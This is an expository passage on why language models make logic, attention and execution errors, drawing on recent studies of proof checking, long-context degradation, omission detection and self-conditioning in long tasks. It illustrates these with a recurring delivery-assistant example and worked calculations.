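Models also make logic errors when they aren't missing any specialist knowledge. In *Opus 4.6’s Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild* (2026), Yiqin Fu describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to compare two ways for party B to pay party A, either a one-time lump sum or a continuing share of revenue. The model correctly wrote that without a revenue share, A has no ongoing stake in sales, but then added that A bears all the risk if sales disappoint. B bears that risk, because A keeps the lump sum whatever happens.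 The model had just stated the premise it needed, so the error probably didn't come from a missing fact or a misread contract.

In a second case, Fu told the model to take A's side in reviewing a contract. It suggested moving a liability from A to B, then warned that this would hurt A. Asked about the first error, the model suggested that it had moved from one disadvantage to the next because the text read well that way. Fu rightly treats this as conjecture, because a model's explanation of its own mistake is newly generated text, not a record of the computation. Fu had built agents to check the model's work for completeness and accurate quotations, but none to check whether its conclusions followed.

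### Right answers with faulty reasoning

The easiest check is to compare the final answer with an answer key, but this misses any bad argument that reaches the right answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a false step. A model can still reach the right answer by recalling it, by guessing, or by making two errors that cancel. Not all 24 are logic errors, since a false claim about physics also counts as a false step. The answer key can also be wrong. Of 99 questions that the researchers examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

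Giving the answer key to a model that checks reasoning helps less than the gain in overall accuracy suggests. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the solutions, with and without the correct answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, rose from 0.64 to 0.80 with the answer. But the models became better only at flagging solutions with wrong answers, and showed no evidence of improvement on the 24 that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

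The researchers then left the solutions unchanged and changed the answer key. When the key matched a faulty solution's wrong answer, seven of the checkers flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the faulty solutions. When the key gave a wrong answer for a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags were for a step in the middle of the reasoning. To a large extent, the checkers were comparing the solution's final answer with the key and then picking a step to mark as wrong.

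Models have quickly improved at writing full proofs in mathematics competitions. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) evaluated the proofs of 11 reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and found substantial limitations, although such models already did well in contests that mark only the answer. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 Olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). However, models still often claimed to have proved false statements when the material came from recent research.

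### Locating the first wrong step

A more demanding check examines each step. Researchers usually ask the checker to find the first wrong step, because later steps may be valid reasoning from a false result. BIG-Bench Mistake was the first benchmark to set this task explicitly, and ProcessBench (2025) extended it to mathematical solutions in which people had marked the first error. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes two ways to fail on a faulty solution, accepting every step or marking the wrong step as the first error.

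*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 350 olympiad-style proofs. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a proof was sound in 88% of cases. In 72%, it correctly identified the first wrong step or found that there was none. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came within two points of that 72%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 48%. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote the proofs, and errors by current models may be harder to find.

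Errors in a proof can be hard to locate. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step to look inconsistent may follow from a mistake several steps earlier. Human experts struggle with this too. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found two common ways in which model judges accept a bad proof. The judge may repeat the flawed reasoning and approve it, or it may invent the missing justification and fail to report the gap. One of their instructions makes use of the second tendency by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. But a prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking made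 models reject many correct proofs, perhaps because a later part of a proof can resolve what looks like a gap in one step.

A strict checker may also reject a valid step because the checker lacks background knowledge. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested an agent that wrote out each step in full and stated whether each premise came from the proof, the literature or elementary background. In a test of only 21 proofs, a judge that read each proof as a whole missed two of the 10 invalid ones, both of which presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous style. The step-by-step agent rejected all 10, but could not verify three of the 11 valid proofs. One of these three relied on specialists' convention of assuming that a certain kind of group is linear. The agent missed this convention and treated the unstated premise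 as a gap.

### Panels of model judges

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single judge with a panel. Each juror first reads the solution independently and lists the faulty steps with reasons. In one example, a proof shows that 1 is an equation's only root with absolute value 1, then concludes that all the other roots have absolute values below 1. This step is invalid because they could also be above 1. In the simplest case, the equation is r² + r − 2 = 0, whose other root is −2.

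The jurors' lists then go either to a judge that merges them or to a debate. The debate's moderator sees only the arguments, not the proof, so that it is less able to impose its own verdict.

The main test used Hard2Verify, a set of 200 model-written competition proofs that took people more than 500 hours to annotate step by step. The score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps flagged and the share of sound steps not flagged, so a judge that flags every step scores zero. GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9. Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 73.7 and missed more than a third of the faulty steps. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model that scored at most 69.3 alone, reached 82.3 after debating. The whole run cost $12, compared with $79 for Opus 4.6.

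Debate itself seems to explain little of this gain. Flagging every step that any juror had flagged worked nearly as well as debate, and better in two of six panels. Majority voting did much worse, because jurors often noticed different errors and a majority seldom agreed on the same step. Panels therefore help mainly because some jurors catch errors that others miss. They can't catch an error that every juror misses, and copies of one model are likely to miss some of the same errors, much as repeated samples share the self-consistent factual errors that Tan and colleagues measured. Adding four weaker models to GPT-5.4 raised its score by only half a point. On DeltaBench, which also covers coding and general reasoning, the gpt-oss panel scored 61.5 and Opus 4.6 scored 58.4.

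These scores measure whether the panel found the faulty steps, not whether it explained the errors correctly. A further experiment gives some indirect evidence about the explanations. Wang, Singh and colleagues returned flagged solutions to the model that had written them for a second attempt. The model solved 71.2% of the problems when it received only the step numbers, and 76.2% when it also received the diagnoses and their severity.

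### Formal proofs of the wrong statement

Lean, a proof assistant, offers a much stronger guarantee. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a core program called the kernel uses fixed rules, not a model's judgement, to check that the proof establishes the theorem. But language models write most of their proofs in ordinary prose, which someone has to translate before Lean can check them.

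Translating a written proof into Lean can change the claim. For example, a model might use the third step of the Christofides proof, that skipping points already visited adds no cost, in a problem with toll roads, where it is false. A translator might add the usual condition that direct trips never cost more than detours. Lean would then accept a correct proof of the amended statement, even though the step in the original proof remains invalid. A formal proof can also bypass an error. If the written proof goes from a to b and from b to c, a formal proof that c follows from a doesn't show that either step was sound. Failure to find a formal proof is also inconclusive, because the claim may be true but too hard for the prover, or may need definitions that Lean's library lacks.

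FaithSieve, the system that Wang, Wu and colleagues built, tries to avoid these problems. It divides a proof into small steps, selects the suspicious ones, and writes down what each must establish. A model translates that claim into Lean, and another check rates how faithful the translation is:

faithfulness = √(premise score × conclusion score) × overall score.

Each score runs from 0 to 1. A translation that preserves the conclusion but keeps only half the premises can score at most √0.5, or about 0.71. If a translation scores too low, the system revises it or treats the result as inconclusive. Otherwise, the system tries to prove the claim, or to refute it if the step looks wrong.

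With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve identified the exact step containing the error, or correctly found no error, in 81% of the olympiad proofs, up from 72% for GPT-5.4 alone. Accuracy fell to 71% when the researchers relaxed the faithfulness check, so formal evidence helped only when the system filtered out bad translations. It fell to 61% when they judged whole steps instead of small ones. The method's remaining weakness is that it relies on a language model to rate the translations, because Lean checks the proof of the formal statement but not whether that statement means what the original author wrote.

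### Recall and reasoning inside a model

All these methods examine text. If a model's internal computations differed between recalling a fact and drawing an inference, an analyst might use the difference to tell a missing lemma from a bad inference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for such differences between tasks that mainly need recall and tasks that mainly need reasoning.

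They gave multiple-choice questions to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and trained simple probes to predict the correct option from the hidden states before the model answered. On two tests of science and biomedical recall, the probes became more accurate in the later layers. On a logic test and a mathematics test, the probes for two of the three models stayed close to the accuracy of always choosing the most common option. The probes for the third model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better than that on both tests, but the gain was still smaller than on the recall tests. The recall tests had used a different prompt from the logic and mathematics tests, so the researchers ran every test with both prompts, and the difference remained.

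The result may reflect timing more than separate mechanisms. A model can have a fact available before it writes anything, but it may have to calculate the answer to a mathematics problem as it writes. The wrong options in reasoning tests also often closely resemble the right one, which could contribute to the result.

The share of near-zero values in the early layers varied widely between tests, but much of that variation depended on how the input ended. Adding "Answer:" to the end of every question changed the ranking of the tests. With or without this addition, the share did not differ significantly between recall and reasoning tests.

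The spread of Qwen2.5-7B's attention over the text fluctuated more while it was writing wrong answers than right ones. This happened on the science test as well as on the logic and mathematics tests, so it may help to detect an error without showing which kind it is. Wang, Wang and colleagues did not alter the model's internal states to see whether its answers changed, so they claim only associations. They compared recall and reasoning across whole tests, and nobody has shown that this comparison can classify a single faulty step in a proof.

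## Attention failures: information that is present but not used

A delivery assistant sent the van to Mill Lane, the address in the ninth email, although the forty-first email gave the new address in Station Road. The model component called attention is only one possible cause of such a failure.

### How the attention mechanism works

Most current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and its position in the text. Attention then lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens, in five steps:

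1. The model multiplies the current token's vector by a matrix of learned numbers. The result is a query, which represents roughly what information that token needs.
2. It multiplies the vector of every available token by a second matrix. The results are keys, which represent roughly what information each token offers.
3. It computes a score for each token by multiplying the query and the key number by number and adding the products.
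4. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. This operation, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.
5. It multiplies each token's content, called its value, by the token's weight, and adds up the results.

Suppose the assistant is about to write a street name and has only three tokens to attend to. The query is (2, 1), and the keys are (2, 0) for "Station", (0, 1) for "thanks" and (0.5, 0) for "van". The scores are 4, 1 and 1. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ about 2.7, "Station" gets a weight of 91% and the other two get 4.5% each. If the value of "Station" is 10 and the other values are 0, the weighted sum is 9.1.

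Adding 18 more irrelevant tokens, each with a score of 1, lowers the weight on "Station" to 50% and the sum to 5.0. With 200 irrelevant tokens in all, the weight is 9% and the sum is 0.9. Each added token has little effect alone, but together they greatly reduce the weight on the relevant one.

A higher score can prevent this dilution. If the score of "Station" rose from 4 to 8.6, its weight would be 91% even among 200 irrelevant tokens. A model with well-tuned queries and keys could therefore find one street name in a very long thread. Real models also repeat the calculation several times in each of many layers, so a signal that is weak in one place may be strong in another.

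### Small errors that add up

In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue that slightly wrong attention explains many mistakes in long, repetitive tasks such as arithmetic. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they showed an example in which a model added 9627541239 and 2928938366 and wrote 12556479065. The correct sum is 12556479605.

This answer has all eleven digits of the correct sum, but the 6 and the 0 near the end are swapped. In the tens column, 3 + 6 plus a carried 1 makes 10, so the digit is 0. In the hundreds column, 2 + 3 plus a carried 1 makes 6. A model could do both additions correctly and still produce this answer by taking a digit from the wrong column when it writes out the result, though anyone marking it would call it a calculation error. Each step of a long addition requires only one digit from each number and a carry,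 but the model has to pick them out from many similar tokens. The example fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody traced how the model arrived at the two digits.

To turn the idea into a formula, Raju and Netrapalli compare two imaginary transformers. One is ideal and performs the task perfectly. The other, the "effective" transformer, has the same design but slightly wrong parameters, including its query and key matrices, and gives the same answers as the real model, including the wrong ones. At each step, the two differ by an error vector. A small error doesn't change the answer, because the model chooses the nearest token, which is still the correct one. Raju and Netrapalli assume that a wrong token appears once the error vector's length exceeds a threshold, τ.

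The error grows with the length of the task, c, such as the number of digits to add. The faulty matrices give every token in the context a slightly wrong weight, and the weighted sum adds up these mistakes. A long addition repeats the same ten digits, so the same mistake can recur and the total can grow in proportion to c. If the mistakes were independent, many would cancel and the total would grow in proportion to √c. Raju and Netrapalli assume linear growth, which gives the error a variance of σ²c², where σ is the amount of noise per token.

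An answer is correct only if every token in it is correct, so the largest error in the run has to stay below the threshold. Raju and Netrapalli assume that this error can point in q independent directions and follows a normal distribution in each. The probability of a correct answer is then

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), where r = qσ²/τ².

Here γ(x, y) is the integral of tˣ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. The noise rate r rises with the noise per token and falls with the amount of error the model can tolerate, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Both r and q depend on the model and the prompt.

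For q = 2 the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If each step instead had a fixed, independent chance of error, a model with 98% accuracy at length 50 would still have about 93% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli report that this assumption fits their data badly. They expect errors at different steps to be linked, because the model uses the same faulty matrices throughout.

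### How well the formula fits

They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. The models had to:

- reverse a list;
- apply a chain of multiplications and additions to a starting number;
- choose non-adjacent numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible;
- write out the first moves of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks;
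- add decimal numbers;
- add decimal numbers by a prescribed method;
- add binary numbers;
- multiply 7869 by numbers of increasing length.

With r and q fitted separately to each model and task, the curve matched the measured accuracy well in 23 of the 24 combinations, though it was too high for Flash on short lists. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, even though the prompt supplied the algorithm. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence against the claim in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) that reasoning itself collapses on such puzzles.

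The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro switches between methods as the numbers get longer, in which case no single effective model can describe it. They then told Pro to split the numbers into digits, pair them up, add each pair and carry. The prompt avoided the word "addition" so that Pro would not use a method it had already learned. Pro's accuracy then followed the formula's curve, which supports their suspicion.

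A good fit is stronger evidence that errors accumulate than that they come from attention. Nobody looked inside the models, and any error that grows with length until it crosses a threshold could produce a similar curve. It is also unclear from the data how the errors add up, because a version of the formula for independent errors fitted the chained calculations about as well. Raju and Netrapalli preferred the other version because its values of q were small enough to interpret as a number of competing tokens. That interpretation doesn't work for binary addition, where each digit has only one wrong alternative but the fitted values of q run from 5.2 to 9.5.

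They also tried to reduce the errors by making the relevant tokens easier to find. For multiplication, they prompted Flash to write each number as a polynomial, which labeled every digit with its place. The digit in the hundreds place, for example, became the coefficient of x². Flash's noise rate fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, and it did better than Pro did with the ordinary prompt. This is what one would expect if the model had been picking digits from the wrong places. But the new prompt also changed the method of multiplication and included an instruction to check carefully for missing or repeated digits, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

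### Longer inputs with the same information

Arithmetic on longer numbers requires more steps as well as more text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by adding only irrelevant text to otherwise unchanged problems. They took short problems in arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and inserted essays between the necessary information at the start and the question at the end. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word.

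The two main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both small and open. When essays brought the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as without the essays, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24 points. Du and colleagues then replaced the essays in ways that ruled out other explanations.

| Added text | Explanation it addresses | Accuracy lost at 30,000 tokens |
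|---|---|---|
| Blank spaces between the information and the question | Distracting words | At least 7 points; 48 for Llama on sums of three numbers |
| Blank spaces before the information, which stands next to the question | Distance between the information and the question | Up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral |
| Tokens that the attention mechanism has to ignore | Weight on irrelevant tokens | 8 to 50 points, depending on the model and task |

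The last row is hard to reconcile with dilution. When the software hides the added tokens from attention, they get no weight, so they cannot reduce the weight on the useful tokens. The only remaining change is that the question is further from the information. Du and colleagues relate the loss to the positions that models are trained on. The accumulating errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe may still explain the effect of long additions, but they cannot explain this result if the errors come from irrelevant tokens.

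Du and colleagues conclude that length alone does harm, but no single row shows this. The hidden tokens still separate the information from the question, and the blank spaces placed before the information can still draw some attention, so the two losses could have different causes.

Larger models did much better. With blank spaces in the gap, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 kept a perfect score on sums at every length. GPT-4o lost 7 to 8.5 points on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 to 9.

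It isn't always clear whether the resulting errors are attention failures. In one example, a model is given 25,000 blank spaces and a problem that says x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. It correctly writes that x2 equals 100, then writes that it doesn't have the value of x2 and can't find x3. The model failed to use information that appeared twice, once in the problem and once in its own working. But someone who saw only the last step could also call it a logic error, because the conclusion contradicts a premise the model had just stated.

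### Position, distraction and very long inputs

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) reported that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long input and worst when it was in the middle. More recent models still show this pattern. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a restricted set of outputs instead of writing freely. With inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three were least accurate when the sentence they needed was near the middle.

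*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. For each ability, it averaged a model's scores over a range of lengths, then combined these averages into an overall score. The average for lengths up to 1 million gives about half its weight to inputs longer than 512,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro led for lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 led for lengths up to 1 million. Extending the range to 1 million lowered the overall score by an average of 24% across the 26 models, but by only 8.5% for Opus 4.6.

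The losses varied widely between abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for retrieving specific information fell from 85.0 to 49.7, while its score for learning a task from examples in the input was still 98.3 at the longer range. A single figure for how much text a model can handle would hide this difference. Attention failures don't account for all of the lost accuracy, because Huang and colleagues' software cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's limit, so some models never received all the information.

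The content of the extra text also matters. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, gave seven models the same questions from 11 existing tests with different kinds of irrelevant material. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 with no irrelevant material, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history and 48.0 with text another model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. In the delivery example, an email about another customer's move to Station Street would probably cause more trouble than a newsletter.

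The effect of the look-alike text varied widely between tests. On one set of questions that require facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84 to 33. On competition mathematics it fell only from 87.7 to 83.2, perhaps because it is easier to tell which information belongs to a mathematics problem. Some of the larger losses may not be attention failures, because trusting a misleading document is a misjudgment of a source, which is different from overlooking the right one.

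Lee and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not help the models ignore the added material, and that accuracy fell as reasoning traces grew longer. Giving a model tools raised its scores on clean inputs but lowered them on noisy ones, partly because the agent treated irrelevant text as evidence and carried it into later steps. On the look-alike texts, the small model Qwen3-4B's score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 when training rewarded correct answers, and to 33.4 when it also rewarded identifying the helpful information.

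### Noticing what is missing

Suppose the assistant's schedule leaves out the pharmacy. To notice, a checker has to compare the schedule with the emails and find what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on this kind of comparison. Each model received a complete document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, and the whole input averaged only 5,000 tokens.

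A simple program can solve this task perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, had an F1 score of 71.2, and no model scored more than 40 on code. F1 combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of listed lines that were missing, so a model that copies out the entire document gets a low score. Models were far better at finding lines that Fu and colleagues had added. Three of them scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code, and their scores were on average 57% lower when they had to find omissions.

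Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because attention can match a query to the keys of an added line, but a gap has no keys to match. To test this, they put the words "missing line" in angle brackets in place of each removed line. The score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking, rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and that of Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2 to 62.1. The improvement fits the hypothesis, but the marker also shows where to look, which would help any reader. The missing line is still in the complete document, so a model could in principle find it by checking each line in turn.

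Models in 2026 still have difficulty detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of notes on medical consultations, found that model judges tend to miss omitted facts. It contrasts this with a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. A frontier model detected wrongly included items at a rate well above its false-alarm rate, but its detection rate for missing items was indistinguishable from its false-alarm rate. This task partly tests stored knowledge, because the missing answer, such as a synonym, may not appear anywhere in the input. Failing to detect an omission is an attention failure only if the model could have found it by comparing texts in its context.

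Models may also fail to detect that a document never mentions what the user asks about. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, accuracy was a median of 10.4 points lower, and most models more often invented answers about things absent from the documents. Llama 3.3 70B did so 54% of the time, up from 42% at the shorter length. An invented answer is a factual error, but the model makes it after failing to establish that the documents contain no answer.

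### Testing whether the model used a passage

An analyst who suspects an attention failure should first check whether the harness deleted the email about Station Road before it reached the model. If the email did reach the model, rerunning the task with small changes can help show why the assistant ignored it. Whether the harness deleted information also matters in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games.

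If the assistant uses the right address after the email is moved next to the request, the email's position probably mattered. Adding a copy there instead keeps the thread in order, but it also signals that the email is important. Repeating an irrelevant email in another run would show whether any extra text has the same effect. Because a model's answers vary, each version needs several runs.

The analyst can learn more by giving the assistant only the request and the customer's two emails. If it still chooses Mill Lane, the length of the thread is not the cause, and the assistant may not understand that the later email replaces the earlier one. If it chooses Station Road, the analyst can restore the original length with blank text, as Du and colleagues did, and then with unrelated emails, as in Lee and colleagues' tests. If the error returns with blank text, that suggests length or position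 is the cause. If it returns only with the unrelated emails, that suggests distraction.

The analyst can also ask the assistant to quote the customer's current address and the email it comes from, then use a text search to check that the quotation is genuine. If the assistant quotes Mill Lane, it has probably missed or misunderstood the update. A correct quotation doesn't show that the assistant used the update, because a model may find a passage when asked for it and still not use it when solving the problem. Llama's 970 perfect recitations came from separate runs, so they don't show what it retrieved in the runs that failed.

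Quoting can also correct the failure. Du and colleagues had a model recite the relevant information, then gave it only that recitation and the question in a new prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original input, Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a standard test of long inputs. But if the recitation leaves out the changed address, the second prompt won't include it either.

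None of this works well for omissions, because a model can't quote a line that isn't there. A checker can instead list everything the output should contain and look for each item separately. In one example from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a judge that read the whole note approved it, while a procedure that checked one fact at a time identified the missing fact. For the delivery round, a checker would extract the twelve customers from the emails and search the schedule for each one.

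### Why attention weights are weak evidence

Researchers can read an open model's attention weights directly, but a weight does not show how much information a token contributed. A high weight on the ninth email and a low one on the forty-first would therefore not be enough to explain why the van went to Mill Lane. In the three-token example, "Station" had a weight of 91% and a value of 10, so it contributed 9.1. With a value of 0, it would have contributed nothing. After the first layer, a token's vector also contains information from other tokens, so a later layer may get part of the address by attending to the word "thanks".

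Lee and colleagues found that models put more attention weight on distracting text when they answered wrongly. The distraction may have caused the wrong answers, or the models may have already gone wrong and then attended to text that supported the mistake. Telling these apart requires changing the attention weights and seeing whether the answer changes too. Du and colleagues came close to this when they forced two models to ignore all the irrelevant tokens. Accuracy still fell as the input got longer, so a model may answer wrongly even when it attends only to the relevant text.

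## Poor planning: what still fails when the plan is supplied

In the delivery example, the assistant always sent the van to the nearest remaining customer, so the van reached the pharmacy two hours late. The assistant had every address and driving time right but chose a bad order. Even with a good order, the van could have been late if the assistant had skipped a stop or copied a time wrongly.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. In one of its examples, an agent books flights, and the plan might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. An agent could follow this plan and still book the wrong flight because it misread one baggage allowance.

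### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues measured execution alone by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. The words are the plan, because they specify what to look up and when. The numbers change from run to run, so a model can't have memorised them.

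Four turns with values from the paper's sample prompt look like this:

| Turn | Word | Value | Calculation | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 0 + 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 88 − 31 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | 57 − 64 | −7 |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −7 − 32 | −39 |

Suppose a model writes 67 in turn 2, 3 in turn 3 and −29 in turn 4. Three of its four totals are wrong, but it made only one mistake, because 67 − 64 is 3 and 3 − 32 is −29. Turn accuracy measures whether the model updated its own previous total correctly, so turns 3 and 4 count as correct. Task accuracy measures whether the model has made no mistakes so far, so the run fails from turn 2 onwards.

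The main test used four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. Each received one word per turn and had to answer without a reasoning trace. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its 100 runs. If mistakes were equally likely on every turn, its accuracy would be about 95% per turn.

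Larger models kept going for more turns, even though the task didn't require them to recall facts or find a plan, which are common explanations for the advantage of large models.

Bad planning can't explain these failures. With one word per turn, a model has no steps to choose or order and no time to divide between them. A model that had misunderstood the task would have failed on the first turn.

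Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they received each number directly and had to add it to a running total, their accuracy declined slowly, and less than in the full task. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the total while looking up new values.

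Execution errors fit within the existing five categories. If a model takes the wrong value from the dictionary or misreads its own last total, that is an attention failure. If it reads both correctly but subtracts wrongly, the mistake is closer to a logic error. The totals alone don't show which happened in a given turn.

### How earlier mistakes cause new ones

Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. The growing length of the conversation could explain this, since long inputs reduce accuracy even when the added text is blank. Or a model might make more mistakes when its earlier ones are in the conversation.

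To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy since the first turn comes from length. If two histories are equally long but one contains more errors, the difference in accuracy comes from the errors.

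Both explanations were right. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even after an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. An inherited wrong total doesn't explain the further drop, because turn accuracy only measures whether the model updates that total correctly. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

Length alone had little effect on larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text treats a series of wrong answers as a pattern to continue, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

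Thinking removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models, which stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reinforcement learning may have directed them more toward solving the task than toward continuing the text. The test software also deleted the reasoning traces from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their previous answers. They would therefore have had to add up all the words again, which prevents an earlier wrong total from carrying over but takes more computation. Without such training, Gemma 3 models prompted to write out their steps still showed self-conditioning.

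The researchers also tried telling models to check the previous total before continuing. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns worked much better, but this is safe only because each new total depends on nothing earlier than the previous total. A delivery assistant that saw only recent messages might lose a new address the customer had given earlier.

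A further test measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a reasoning trace, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. Among 2025 models that write a reasoning trace before answering, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. This test leaves some room for planning, because a model adding 2,000 words has to decide whether and how often to write down subtotals.

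Something like self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. From their own reading, they roughly estimate that this happened in 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. The failures they counted include inefficient plans that resulted from earlier errors, so in real tasks poor execution can also lead to poor planning.

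### Testing plans before anyone carries them out

*Agent Planning Benchmark* tests plans without executing them. In 1,109 of its 4,209 cases, a model has to write a complete plan in advance, including every tool it would use. In another 900, the model sees a partly completed task and the results so far, and has to choose the next one to three actions. Another language model judges whether the plan would work and labels any errors in it. A plan can differ from the reference solution and still count as correct.

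People identified the six error categories by inspecting failed plans with the help of a language model. The table gives the percentage of cases with each error for two of the 12 models. A case can have several errors.

| Category | What it covers | GPT-5, whole plan | GPT-5, next steps | Qwen3-VL-235B, whole plan | Qwen3-VL-235B, next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal understanding | Misreading what the user wants | 0.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
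| Incompleteness | Leaving out subtasks or stopping too early | 2.9 | 0.8 | 17.8 | 1.4 |
| Constraint violation | Breaking an explicit instruction or limit | 16.4 | 5.9 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Logic error | Impossible order, missing prerequisites, circular reasoning | 6.3 | 16.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 |
| Tool use | Misunderstanding what a tool does | 2.3 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 13.3 |
| Hallucination | Inventing facts or intermediate results | 3.8 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 2.4 |
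| *Plans judged correct* | | *74.5* | *77.4* | *21.8* | *60.2* |

These labels don't match the five kinds of failure. An impossible order of steps is labelled a logic error, but among the five kinds it is a planning failure. A constraint violation may be an attention failure if the model overlooked the instruction.

All 12 models did worse on whole plans than on next steps, and the gap remained when both tasks used the same 300 samples. Accuracy also fell when models had to predict two or three actions instead of one. A model can therefore be fairly good at choosing the next action and still write a plan whose parts don't fit together. Choosing the next step is probably also easier because the model already knows how the previous steps turned out.

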